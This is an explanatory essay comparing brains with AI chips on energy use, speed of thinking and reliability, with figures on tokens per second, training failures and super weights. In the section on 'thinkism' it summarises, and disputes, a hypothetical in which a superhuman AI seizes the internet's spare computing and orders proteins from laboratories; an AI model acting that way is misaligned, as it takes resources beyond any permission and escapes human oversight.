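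Byrnes gives another reason real chips lose so much energy in their wires. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage. A wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a signal clearly, but the transistor at the far end needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably. Engineers use the higher voltage for both, so the wires lose about 500,000 times as much energy as they need to. Byrnes describes several possible remedies, including tiny devices that would raise the voltage just before each transistor. A group at IBM worked on one design but seems to have given up, and he doesn't expect a solution soon.

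A contestant called spxtr tested Cannell's limit against a real cable. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which Oldenziel posted in July 2023, 100 metres of a certain coaxial cable turns 0.906 watts of a one-watt signal into heat. At that power the cable can in theory carry 160 billion bits a second, so it loses about 6 × 10^-17 joules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum for ordinary wires. The cable is nearly 3 centimetres thick, too thick to use inside a chip, but it shows that the energy lost per millimetre depends on the wire's design.

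Oldenziel gave four contestants $150 each for advancing the debate, but did not rule on who was right. He had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but came to think that the model of wires as rows of segments was probably invalid. Cannell still defended it. Textbook physics supports Byrnes, though he also describes the remedies as hard, which gives Cannell's view some support for the near future.

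Neurons have less choice than engineers. Bryant and Machta (2022), in *Physical constraints in intracellular signaling*, agree that moving information has no fundamental cost, but they calculated a minimum for cells, which have to send signals through salty water and thin membranes. For an electrical signal between two channels in a flat membrane, the least cost per bit is

π ln 2 × r² / (σ₁σ₂) × kT,

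where r is the distance and σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of the sender and receiver. If both are 5 nanometres across and they are a thousandth of a millimetre apart, a bit costs about 87,000 kT, or 126,000 times the Landauer limit. Doubling the distance quadruples the cost. (The formula does not hold for long axons, which are shaped more like cylinders.)

So a brain could be efficient for something made of cells, while a machine made of other materials could have a much lower minimum energy use. Even for cells, the formula gives only a lower bound, and real neurons may use far more energy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist says that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to pass a single bit along an axon, and that he expects this to be very far from the theoretical limit.

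Cooling offers no easy way around the Landauer limit. The limit is proportional to temperature, so erasing a bit in liquid nitrogen takes only a quarter as much energy as at body temperature. But the heat must then be pumped into warmer surroundings, and even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved. Cooling could still help by making superconductors practical, since they carry current without resistance.

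### How chips compare with brains

Current chips are a long way from the Landauer limit too. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that a logic gate uses between a thousand and a million times the limit each time it switches. Cannell says that GPUs are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their limit, but he measures from a different limit, the least energy a conventional machine could use for the same logic at the same speed and error rate, including its wires. His estimate of a few hundred electrons per switch, at about one volt, comes to more than 10,000 times the Landauer limit, which is within the range that *Photons = Tokens* gives.

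The most familiar unit of work for comparing a chip with a brain is the word. Olin-Ammentorp takes 200 words a minute as a typical speed of talking, so a brain running on 20 watts uses 6 joules per word. He found that 12 language models running on NVIDIA chips used less than this, at an average of two tokens per word. *Photons = Tokens* gives a wider range of 0.36 to 7.2 joules per token, or 0.7 to 14 joules per word, and the human figure falls somewhere in the middle of that range.

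The models are this efficient only when the operator batches many users' requests. The amount of thought behind each word also varies. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before a one-line answer, at 1.8 joules per token, uses as much energy as a brain does in 15 minutes. That could be a good use of energy for a hard proof but very wasteful for a simple question.

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates that the brain performs between 1.5 and 3.5 orders of magnitude more operations per joule than digital AI hardware in sustained use, or roughly 30 to 3,000 times as many. He assumes that chips manage 10^12 operations per joule after accounting for cooling, idle time and waiting for data. For the brain, he assumes 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second, or 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 per joule. These inputs imply a slightly larger advantage than he states, of 50 to 5,000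 times.

Both of these inputs are rough. A Rubin chip performs about 25 trillion operations per joule at its advertised peak, half of Sharma's lowest figure for the brain. Carlsmith's range for the brain starts a hundred times lower than Sharma's, and at its low end the brain would be only half as efficient as a chip in sustained use. Olin-Ammentorp counts each synaptic event as one operation and estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips he surveyed fall below that range, but some that use very low-precision numbers reach it, and he expects digital chips to close the gap within about a decade.

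| Unit of work | Brain | AI hardware | More efficient | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 6 joules | 0.7–14 joules | Roughly equal | Olin-Ammentorp; *Photons = Tokens* |
| One synaptic event, or one operation on a chip | 3.5–35 trillion per joule | Under 3.5 trillion per joule for most chips | Usually the brain | Olin-Ammentorp |
| One estimated brain operation, or one operation on a chip in sustained use | 50–5,000 trillion per joule | 1 trillion per joule | The brain, by 50 to 5,000 times | Sharma |
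| Learning from scratch | 22 megawatt-hours for a whole body over 25 years | Up to thousands of megawatt-hours | The brain, for a single learner | Olin-Ammentorp |

The brain's biggest energy advantage over AI is in learning. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) say in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime using orders of magnitude less energy than AI. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that 25 years of human life take about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The largest training runs he lists use billions of watt-hours, and one billion would sustain about 46 people from birth to age 25. But the energy used to train one model can be spread across thousands of copies.

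How close the brain or a machine comes to the Landauer limit depends on how many bit erasures are counted. *Photons = Tokens* counts only the dozen or so bits needed to specify a token, and finds that AI uses 5 × 10^19 times the minimum energy. By the same method, a person talking uses about 9 × 10^19 times the minimum. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the power that the brain uses for computing and communication at 1.26 times the Landauer limit. It assumes that the brain performs 6 × 10^18 operations a second, about 60 times the top of Carlsmith's range, and that each operation erases 128 bits. If each of Olin-Ammentorp's synaptic events counted as one erasure, the same brain would use more than a million times the minimum.

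The answer also depends on which energy use is counted. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) argue in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that such comparisons are meaningful only if researchers state which energy flows they count and hold the task fixed. A brain cannot work without a body, and including the body's 100 watts raises human energy use from 6 joules a word to 30. Similarly, a data centre's cooling and power supply add 20 to 50% to the energy its computers use.

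### Using more power

Even if Cannell is right that no conventional machine can do the brain's work on much less power than the brain uses, a machine can use more power, because it isn't limited by what a person can eat. One contestant in the prize thread said that if an AI matched a person but needed 1,000 times the brain's power, its electricity would still cost well below the local minimum wage. That much power is about 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

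Efficiency limits how many such machines the world could run. Cannell calculates that 250 million of them, at 20 kilowatts each, would use 5 terawatts, which is more than his figure for the world's entire power output. Efficiency matters even more for robots that carry their own power supply. An eight-hour shift at 20 kilowatts would use 160 kilowatt-hours, about as much as the batteries of two electric cars hold, although a data centre could do most of a robot's computing and communicate with it by radio.

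A single large machine faces no comparable limit. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as 5 million brains. If its chips were 5,000 times less efficient than brain tissue, the worst case on Sharma's figures, it would still do as much computing as 1,000 brains, and the electricity would cost about $10 an hour for each brain's worth of computing.

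## How fast machines think, and what they must wait for

On Bostrom's figures, a chip's clock runs ten million times faster than a neuron fires, but a machine would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk about fears of AI, lists a similar assumption about speed among the premises of Bostrom's argument. On that premise, an artificial mind would work in microseconds, the time scale of electronics, while brains take hours. Anyone can check the claim about speed by timing a language model.

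### From clock ticks to words

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post written when the H100 was NVIDIA's newest AI chip, calculates how long a language model needs to write one token. It uses measurements from an older chip, the A100, whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Even fetching a number from the nearest cache, a small store of fast memory, takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next-nearest cache takes 200 to 350.

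Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, which combines lists of numbers with large grids of weights. The A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,300 ticks, for any matrix multiplication at all. To keep most of its arithmetic circuits busy, it needs a multiplication large enough to take about 100 microseconds. A large model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen one after the other, and each layer needs the result of the layer before. The time per token is therefore about

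100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds,

which allows 50 tokens a second. The chip can work on other users' requests during those 20 milliseconds, but it can't start a user's next token until it has finished the current one.

The chip takes 20 milliseconds to produce a token, and its clock ticks 28 million times in that period. A person talking at 200 words a minute, with two tokens to the word, produces a token every 150 milliseconds, which is time for only 30 spikes at Bostrom's peak rate of 200 hertz. The chip ticks 7 million times faster than the neuron fires, but it needs nearly a million times as many ticks per token as the neuron has time for spikes, so it produces tokens only 7.5 times faster than the person.

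The post concluded that AI models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. A reader objected that whenever AI could do a task at all, it did so far faster than people. The reply was that the size of the gap varies widely between tasks. Computers multiply large numbers at least ten orders of magnitude faster than people do, but AI models producing 50 tokens a second wrote only about 20 times faster than a quick typist.

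### Speeds in late 2026

The calculation assumes 100 microseconds for each multiplication so that the chip is used efficiently. At the A100's minimum of 4.5 microseconds, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds and the model could write 1,100 tokens a second, although most of the arithmetic circuits would be idle.

Memory speed sets a separate limit. A Rubin chip takes 15 milliseconds to read through its main memory, so a model that filled the memory and used every weight for every token could write at most 67 tokens a second for one user. Engineers can raise this limit by dividing the weights among several chips that all read at once. This helps until exchanging results between the chips takes more time than the faster reading saves.

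Many of the best models still run at about the speed in the old calculation. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, found in May 2026 that the fast version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had slowed to about 70 tokens a second, 1.75 times the standard speed, which puts the standard version at about 40. But customers can now get much higher speeds. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Ultrafast mode writes up to eight times faster than its Standard mode and runs on NVIDIA's ordinary Blackwell GPUs.

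The American company Cerebras has changed the hardware instead. Chipmakers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut them apart. Cerebras makes the whole wafer into a single chip about 21 centimetres across, which has room for a lot of fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits. That much would not fit on a normal chip, because fast memory takes up far more space per gigabyte than slower memory, as the newsletter article *Cerebras* explains. The latest version holds 44 gigabytes and reads at 43.2 petabytes a second, according to Cerebras (2026). It can therefore read its whole memory in about a microsecond.

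*Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 750 tokens a second on wafers of this kind, or one every 1.3 milliseconds. If Sol also needs 200 multiplications in a row for each token, each multiplication takes less than 7 microseconds, compared with 100 microseconds in the old calculation.

A smaller model, GPT-OSS-120B, writes more than 4,400 tokens a second on Cerebras's newest machine, the CS-4. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) reports that the CS-4 uses the same generation of wafer as its predecessor and is twice as fast, largely because it runs at a higher clock rate and uses more power. Clock rate is therefore a good guide to speed when two machines share a design.

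The Canadian company Taalas has gone further by building one model's weights permanently into a chip. *Hardwired*, an article about the company, says that a single transistor in its HC1 chip can store four bits of a weight and do the multiplication, so the chip never fetches weights from memory. The transistor resembles a synapse in this respect. The HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, at about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. Cerebras's wafers ran the same model at about 1,900. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so by the old method of counting it does 64 multiplications in a row for each token, and the HC1 spends about 0.9 microseconds on each multiplication.

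| System | Model | Tokens per second for one user | Time per token | Compared with talking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person talking | None | About 7 | 150 milliseconds | Same | Olin-Ammentorp |
| A100, as calculated | A large model with 100 layers | 50 | 20 milliseconds | 7.5 times faster | *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* |
| Cerebras wafers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 750 | 1.3 milliseconds | 110 times faster | Er |
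| Cerebras CS-4 | GPT-OSS-120B | 4,400 | 0.23 milliseconds | 660 times faster | Cerebras |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 | 0.06 milliseconds | 2,550 times faster | *Hardwired* |

Even the fastest of these systems would have to be nearly 4,000 times faster to reach ten million, and it runs a model far weaker than the best ones.

Tokens per second can also overstate how fast a model gets through its chain of steps. Many operators use speculative decoding, in which a small, quick model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks all the predictions at once. Each correct prediction saves the large model a separate pass through its layers. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that this technique helped Cerebras run Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, at close to 1,000 tokens a second. The technique works best on predictable text, so a model may write routine code much faster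 than an unusual argument.

### What the speed costs

Bigger models are usually better but slower, because each extra layer adds another step to the sequence and extra weights mean more data to move. A machine can therefore match the quality of human thinking before it matches the speed. In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one participant gave the example of chess in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue played about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer to do so in the time allowed. A chess program on an ordinary computer would have needed orders of magnitude more time than a top player to play as well.

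Batching more requests together raises total throughput but slows the output each user receives, and prices reflect this tradeoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a million tokens of output at $50. Customers pay half as much if they accept slower processing, and twice as much for Fast mode. Fast mode for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol is up to 2.5 times faster than standard, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*.

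Operators can reduce the conflict by giving each kind of work to the hardware that suits it. When a model reads a prompt, it has all the tokens in advance and can process them in parallel, which GPUs do well. It has to write its answer one token at a time, which suits the wafers. Talpade (2026) reports in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* that splitting the work this way produces five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed.

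The main drawback of the HC1, which draws only about 200 watts, is that it can run only the model built into it. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* explains that Taalas can switch to a new model by changing two metal layers of the design, but only for chips that have not left the factory. A customer who wants a better model has to buy new hardware. The HC1 has some ordinary memory for small adjustments to the model, but it can't rewrite its main weights the way a brain changes its synapses.

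Very large machines are also limited by the time signals take to cross them, a limit Bostrom calculated. A commenter on the clock-speed post proposed giving every weight in a model its own multiplying circuit. For a model with 175 billion weights, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, and the commenter thought the result could run a million times faster than a brain. Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation assumes a similar machine. Another commenter replied that a chip with 10^15 such circuits would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a single clock for the whole chip could tick only about 300,000 times a second.

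The first commenter answered that engineers would use thousands of separate chips, each with its own fast clock. That would keep the arithmetic fast, but producing each token would still require waiting for signals to travel between the chips. The objection therefore applies to the time per token, even if it doesn't apply to clock speed.

Today's machines are too small for the speed of light to matter much. Cerebras gives the delay between two of its wafers as 2 microseconds at best, long enough for light to travel 400 metres through optical fibre. Wafers in neighbouring racks are much closer than that, so most of the delay must come from the electronics that send and receive the signal. These delays add up in a big model. Cerebras says its machines can support models with more than 50 trillion weights. At half a byte per weight, a model that size would fill the memory of nearly 570 wafers.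 If each token had to pass through all of them in turn, the transfers alone would take 1.1 milliseconds, limiting the model to about 900 tokens a second however fast its arithmetic was.

### How fast people are

Adults read about 240 words a minute. At that rate, a 100,000-word novel takes about seven hours to read. GPT-5.6 Sol at full speed could write that many words in under five minutes.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour, not just language, carries only about 10 bits of information a second. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which makes about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in other skilled activities, though the senses take in about a billion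 bits a second. At the typist's 5 bits a word, Sol's 375 words a second come to about 1,900 bits a second, or about 190 times the human rate.

These figures measure a mind's output, which can be very different from the amount of thinking behind it. A chess player who spends 20 minutes choosing one of 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or 0.004 bits a second, while thinking hard the whole time. A language model often writes out its working, so its output includes much of what would be silent thought in a person. A person who sees the answer at once doesn't need the 10,000 tokens of working that a model might write first. How fast a machine can produce extra working is a separate question from whether that working improves the answer.

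It is therefore fairer to compare how long each takes to complete the same task from start to finish. VentureBeat's report on Kimi K2.6 gives a speed of close to 1,000 tokens a second, at which writing a 500-token reply takes about half a second. The complete response took 5.6 seconds, so about nine-tenths of the wait was for something other than writing the reply.

### When only part of a job gets faster

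Amdahl's law, which Sotala applied to splitting work among processors, also covers a job in which only one part gets faster. If that part took up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a project takes ten years, and one of those years is spent waiting for experiments. A thinker a million times faster gets through the other nine years of work in less than five minutes. The project still takes just over a year, because the experiments take as long as before. The overall speed-up is just under 10, and thinking even faster can't raise it above 10.

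The same thing happens on a smaller scale when AI writes software. Harris points out that fast answers matter most when an AI agent repeats a loop many times, writing code, running a tool, checking the result and deciding what to do next. But faster answers don't make the tool run faster. If the agent spends 60% of its time writing and 40% waiting for tools, making the writing eight times faster makes the whole loop only 2.1 times faster.

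People and organisations also add delays. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match either increase.

Amdahl's law offers a rough explanation for such a result. If programmers wrote code 2.8 times faster and releases came 1.3 times faster, coding would have been about 36% of the work behind a release, and even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. This estimate is loose because 180% is the top of the range and more coding activity is not quite the same as faster coding. Some of the extra code may also have been less useful. AI could speed up testing and review too, but it would have to speed up nearly everything before software came out many times faster.

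### Thinkism

Kelly thinks science has a similar bottleneck. In *Thinkism* (2008), he used that word for the belief that a clever enough mind can solve problems by thought alone. He criticized a scenario in which a superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, then takes a few more hours to work out protein folding, the way a chain of molecules takes on its shape. It then orders artificial proteins from laboratories and two days later has the beginnings of a technology for building tiny machines. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

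He argued that nobody could work out how the body ages just by reading and thinking about every scientific paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because researchers have to wait for processes such as a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. A computer can simulate a cell faster than real time, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells, which function at their normal speed.

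Deutsch and Pinker disagree about much else, but both agree with Kelly here. In their conversation with Walker, Pinker said that the world limits how quickly anyone can gain knowledge, and gave clinical trials as an example. Deutsch applied the point to the fear that an AI might rapidly make itself more and more powerful. He thought people with this fear expected the AI to improve its own hardware. That would require scientific experiments, which take time however fast the machine thinks. He therefore called the runaway growth one of the least plausible parts of the story.

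*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, accepts that science needs experiments but disputes how many and how long they must take. It begins with advances that came late. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody used them to discover cells until the seventeenth century. In such cases, people seem to have lacked the idea more than the data.

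These examples count against Kelly because they suggest a better thinker could get more out of what people already know. But they are easy to pick with hindsight. For every balloon the Romans could have built, there may have been many ideas that looked just as good but would have failed, and someone would have had to try them to find out.

The reply also argues that intelligent minds can reach conclusions from very little information. In one study, half the participants recognised a six-by-seven-pixel portrait of Napoleon, which the reply counts as 168 bits. But those people had seen pictures of Napoleon before and had spent their lives looking at faces, so the 168 bits only had to distinguish him from the faces they already knew. Someone who had never seen a picture of him could not have learned his name from the pixels, however long they looked. A fast mind can make better use of existing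 knowledge, but someone has to collect that knowledge first.

*Think Twice* lists four ways to speed up experiments themselves. Researchers can run each one faster, run it more efficiently, run many at once, or choose more useful ones to begin with. The reply suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. This matters a great deal in Amdahl's formula. If better choices and parallel work cut the waiting by a factor of *e*, the speed-up becomes

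S = 1 / ((1 − *p*)/*e* + *p*/*s*).

If the experiments in the ten-year project ran one after another, cutting them from a thousand to ten would make *e* equal to 100. The year of waiting would shrink to less than four days, and the project would finish nearly 1,000 times faster. If the machine could only halve the waiting, the project would finish 20 times faster. The speed-up therefore depends far more on *e* than on whether the machine thinks a thousand or a million times faster than a person.

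Nobody knows how large *e* could be, and it must vary between fields. Laboratory robots already test many chemicals at once, which raises the throughput of experiments but does not reduce their latency. A trial that has to show that patients live five years longer will take at least five years, whether it has a hundred patients or a million. Researchers sometimes use an early sign, such as a change in the blood, to predict the final result, but they need long trials to establish that the sign is reliable.

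The reply's best historical case is the Second World War, which it credits with producing radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. It estimates that innovation was three to four times faster than before the war. This is probably too high, because some of the work had begun in the 1930s. Governments also spent enormous sums on laboratories, factories and test flights, so the war is better evidence that running more experiments at once speeds up innovation than that innovation can happen with fewer experiments.

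The AI in Kelly's scenario solved protein folding within hours. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them, and it can produce a prediction in minutes, while an experiment might take months. Kelly had doubted this kind of leap, but AlphaFold also supports his claim that the data have to come from somewhere, because DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over half a century.

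Some problems can't be solved without new data, however fast the thinker. Physicists proposed the Higgs particle in 1964, but their theory did not predict its mass. A mind a million times faster would have been left with the same range of possible masses, and someone would still have had to build the collider that found the particle in 2012. Mathematical proofs, by contrast, need no laboratory, so a faster mathematician would have almost nothing to wait for except the computer that checks the result.

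Kelly's conclusion that people can relax is therefore too comforting. He himself accepts that AI will probably speed up discovery significantly, and a tenfold speed-up would fit a century of progress into a decade. Although his argument works well against predictions of overnight miracles, it works much less well against predictions of very rapid change.

Deutsch's point about hardware is also only partly right, because a machine can get faster without new hardware. Harris quotes Philippe Tillet, who leads OpenAI's work on running its models, as saying that Astra can write highly efficient routines for NVIDIA's chips. An AI that improves the programs it runs on can often test a new routine in seconds. But these improvements can only bring a model closer to the top speed its chip allows. To get a faster chip, it would have to wait months for a factory to turn a blank wafer into finished chips.

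## Which is more reliable, a brain or a machine

Bostrom counts reliability among the hardware advantages of machines because neurons are noisy and brains tire and age. Chips make far fewer mistakes per operation than synapses, but a machine built from them can still stop every few hours, while a brain can run for 80 years. Reliability also depends on how much failure the whole system can absorb, whether anyone can repair it, how long it lasts and what supplies it needs.

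### How brains cope with unreliable parts

A synapse passes on only about one spike in five, so the brain gets dependable results by using many synapses. If a signal reaches 100 of them, an average of 20 will pass it on, with a typical variation of 4 either way, or 20% of that average. With 10,000 synapses, the average is 2,000 and the typical variation is 40, or 2%. This works as long as the synapses fail independently.

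In *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, Feng and Du (2026) argue that the brain's noise is useful. One of their examples is stochastic resonance, in which a signal is too weak to make a neuron fire, but random noise sometimes raises the neuron's voltage enough that it does. The neuron fires more often while the signal is present, so its firing reveals a signal it would otherwise have missed. Feng and Du also think that variety among neurons makes the brain robust, because other pathways can compensate when one fails. They call the brain's imperfections "evolutionary triumphs", which seems too generous, since the brain also uses many cells and a lot of energy to average the noise away.

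Brains tolerate gradual cell loss well. People lose about a tenth of the neurons in their cortex between the ages of 20 and 90, and many stay mentally sharp. In Parkinson's disease, tremor and stiffness usually appear only after around half of the dopamine-releasing cells in one small region have died.

Children can recover from much larger losses. Danelli and colleagues (2013) described a boy, EB, whose surgeons removed his left hemisphere when he was two and a half. The left hemisphere handles most language in most people, and EB stopped speaking. Within two years he had recovered nearly all his language. At 14 his language was close to normal, apart from a slightly small vocabulary and some trouble reading loan words. Scans showed activity in his right hemisphere much like that in a typical left hemisphere. EB had no backup to restore, so his remaining hemisphere had to relearn language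 from the people around him. Adults who lose the same tissue usually have severe and lasting problems with language.

Interruptions in the brain's blood supply are much more dangerous. Neurons store hardly any oxygen, so a person whose blood stops reaching the brain passes out in about ten seconds, and permanent damage begins within about five minutes. Small injuries can also kill if they are in the wrong place, such as among the few thousand neurons in the brainstem that set the rhythm of breathing.

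Even a healthy brain needs about eight hours of sleep a day. After 24 hours awake, people do about as badly on some tests as people over the legal alcohol limit for driving. About a third of people over 85 have dementia. Adult brains replace few, if any, of the neurons they lose.

### How chips fail

If every transistor in a Rubin chip switched at every clock tick, the chip would have 8 × 10^20 chances a second to make a mistake. Transistors therefore have to be far more reliable than any synapse.

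Memory still has occasional errors, such as when a cosmic ray strikes a chip and turns a 0 into a 1. Error-correcting memory repairs most of these by storing extra check bits. Each check bit records whether a group of data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Every data bit belongs to a different combination of groups, so if one bit flips, the failed checks identify it and the circuit flips it back. A common design uses 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, cite an error rate for unprotected on-chip memory equivalent to one error every 2.3 years. Error correction makes such errors about 1,000 times rarer, or about one every 2,300 years.

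An error-correcting design that can fix one flipped bit in a block of data cannot fix two. *RangeGuard* (2026) reports that uncorrectable memory errors stopped the training of Meta's Llama 3 model 72 times in 54 days, an average of once every 18 hours across 16,384 GPUs.

Arithmetic circuits mostly lack this protection, and a faulty one can give wrong answers without warning. Dixit and colleagues at Facebook describe a case in which files kept disappearing from a database. After much work, engineers traced the problem to one core, a processing unit within a chip. The core calculated 1.1^53, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156, although it calculated 1.1^52 correctly. The program used this kind of calculation to find a file's size, and when the result was 0, it did not write the file. The machine's logs recorded no error. Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of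 processors with silent faults.

Google has had the same problem. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports a few bad cores per several thousand machines. Meta (2025) puts the rate of silent errors in newer chips at about one device in a thousand. Faults from radiation and similar causes were once the main worry, and engineers had reduced them to one per million devices.

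Silent faults are rare, at one device in a thousand, but they are harder to deal with than noisy synapses. Facebook's bad core gave the same wrong answer every time, so averaging repeated runs on that core would not have helped, and someone had to run the calculation on a different core.

### Keeping 100,000 chips working

The chips training a large model normally work in step, so if one stops, they all stop. If a job needs *N* parts, each of which lasts a time *T* on average, the average wait for the first failure is

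*T* / *N*.

*MCCL* (2026) applies this to the network links in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. If each link lasted five years on average, the first failure would still come in less than half an hour.

Meta's Llama 3 training run in 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Hardware caused 78% of them. The GPUs were not especially unreliable, since together they ran for about 2,400 years of chip time, or about six years per interruption.

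Engineers limit the damage with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights and everything else needed to resume training. After a failure, they replace the broken server with a spare, load the last checkpoint and redo the work done since. For its first Gemini models, Google also kept extra copies in the memory of working machines because those copies load faster. *Gemini* (2023) reports that this raised the share of time the largest job spent on useful training from 85% to 97%.

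*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's newest figures. On about 32,000 GPUs, there were 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. The Llama 3 run, with eight GPUs to a server, had about 3.8, so the machines had become more reliable. But at 100,000 GPUs, something fails every 18 minutes, and restarting the whole cluster takes up to 10 minutes. That can leave as little as 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. If restarting took longer than 18 minutes, the cluster would make almost no progress.

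Salpekar and colleagues solved this by dividing the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs. Each group trains its own copy of the model, and the groups pool their weight changes after each step, as Hinton's identical copies do. When a GPU fails, only its group stops. The others keep training while that group restarts and copies their current weights. This cuts the delay for the whole cluster from 10 minutes to 3. For comparison, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports 93% useful time for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on its own AI chips, called TPUs.

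| Training run | Chips | Share of time spent on useful training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, over three months | 9,600 GPUs | 97% | *The Ghost in the Datacenter* |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 GPUs | Over 90% | *The Ghost in the Datacenter* |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 TPUs | 93% | *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% | Salpekar and colleagues |
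| Meta, restarting the whole cluster | About 100,000 GPUs | 44% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Meta, restarting one group | About 98,000 GPUs | 80% | Salpekar and colleagues |

Checkpoints do not protect against silent errors, because a checkpoint may already contain the error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical problems to seven servers, and finding the cause sometimes took days. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on faulty machines that a cloud company had taken out of service. Most of the errors were small, but they could still lead training to different final weights, and some made the model's performance suddenly worse.

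Google looks for silent errors by immediately repeating any training step with suspicious results and comparing the two runs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that about 0.25% of steps needed repeating and that 6% of the repeats revealed a real hardware error, or about one step in 6,700 overall. The true rate could be higher, since an error that produces plausible numbers would not trigger a repeat.

### What happens when part of a network is missing

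Researchers often set some of a language model's weights to zero to make it cheaper to run, which also shows how much damage the network can take. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which models kept working without 30 to 50% of their weights, even with no retraining. The usual methods for removing weights stop working much beyond 70%, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026).

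But the loss of a single weight can ruin a model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found one such weight among the roughly 7 billion in Llama-7B. When they set it to zero, the model wrote gibberish, and its average score on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some larger than this one, lowered the score by only a point.

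Yu and colleagues call this number a super weight. It sits in an early layer and produces an extremely large signal, which later layers pass along unchanged. One effect is to keep the model from predicting very common words too often. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, its most likely next word was "the", at 9%. Restoring the large signal by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must have other effects too.

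Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models. In five others, they removed the largest weights, saw no measurable effect, and concluded that not every model has this weakness. That doesn't follow, because a super weight doesn't have to be the largest, so they may have removed the wrong weights.

Simple tests can also miss serious damage. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed whole layers from two models that reason at length before answering. Scores on a general knowledge test fell only gradually, but one model lost much of its ability to reason after losing a single layer, and the other after losing two or three. The damaged models often checked the same step again and again. Further training on 10,000 worked examples restored only part of the ability. EB recovered far better from a much larger loss, though he also had years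 of practice.

A brain probably has nothing like a super weight, because no important ability could depend on one synapse if that synapse failed four times out of five. A chip multiplies by a weight correctly almost every time, so ordinary training does little to stop a network from relying on one weight. Engineers can discourage this reliance by switching off random units during training, a method called dropout.

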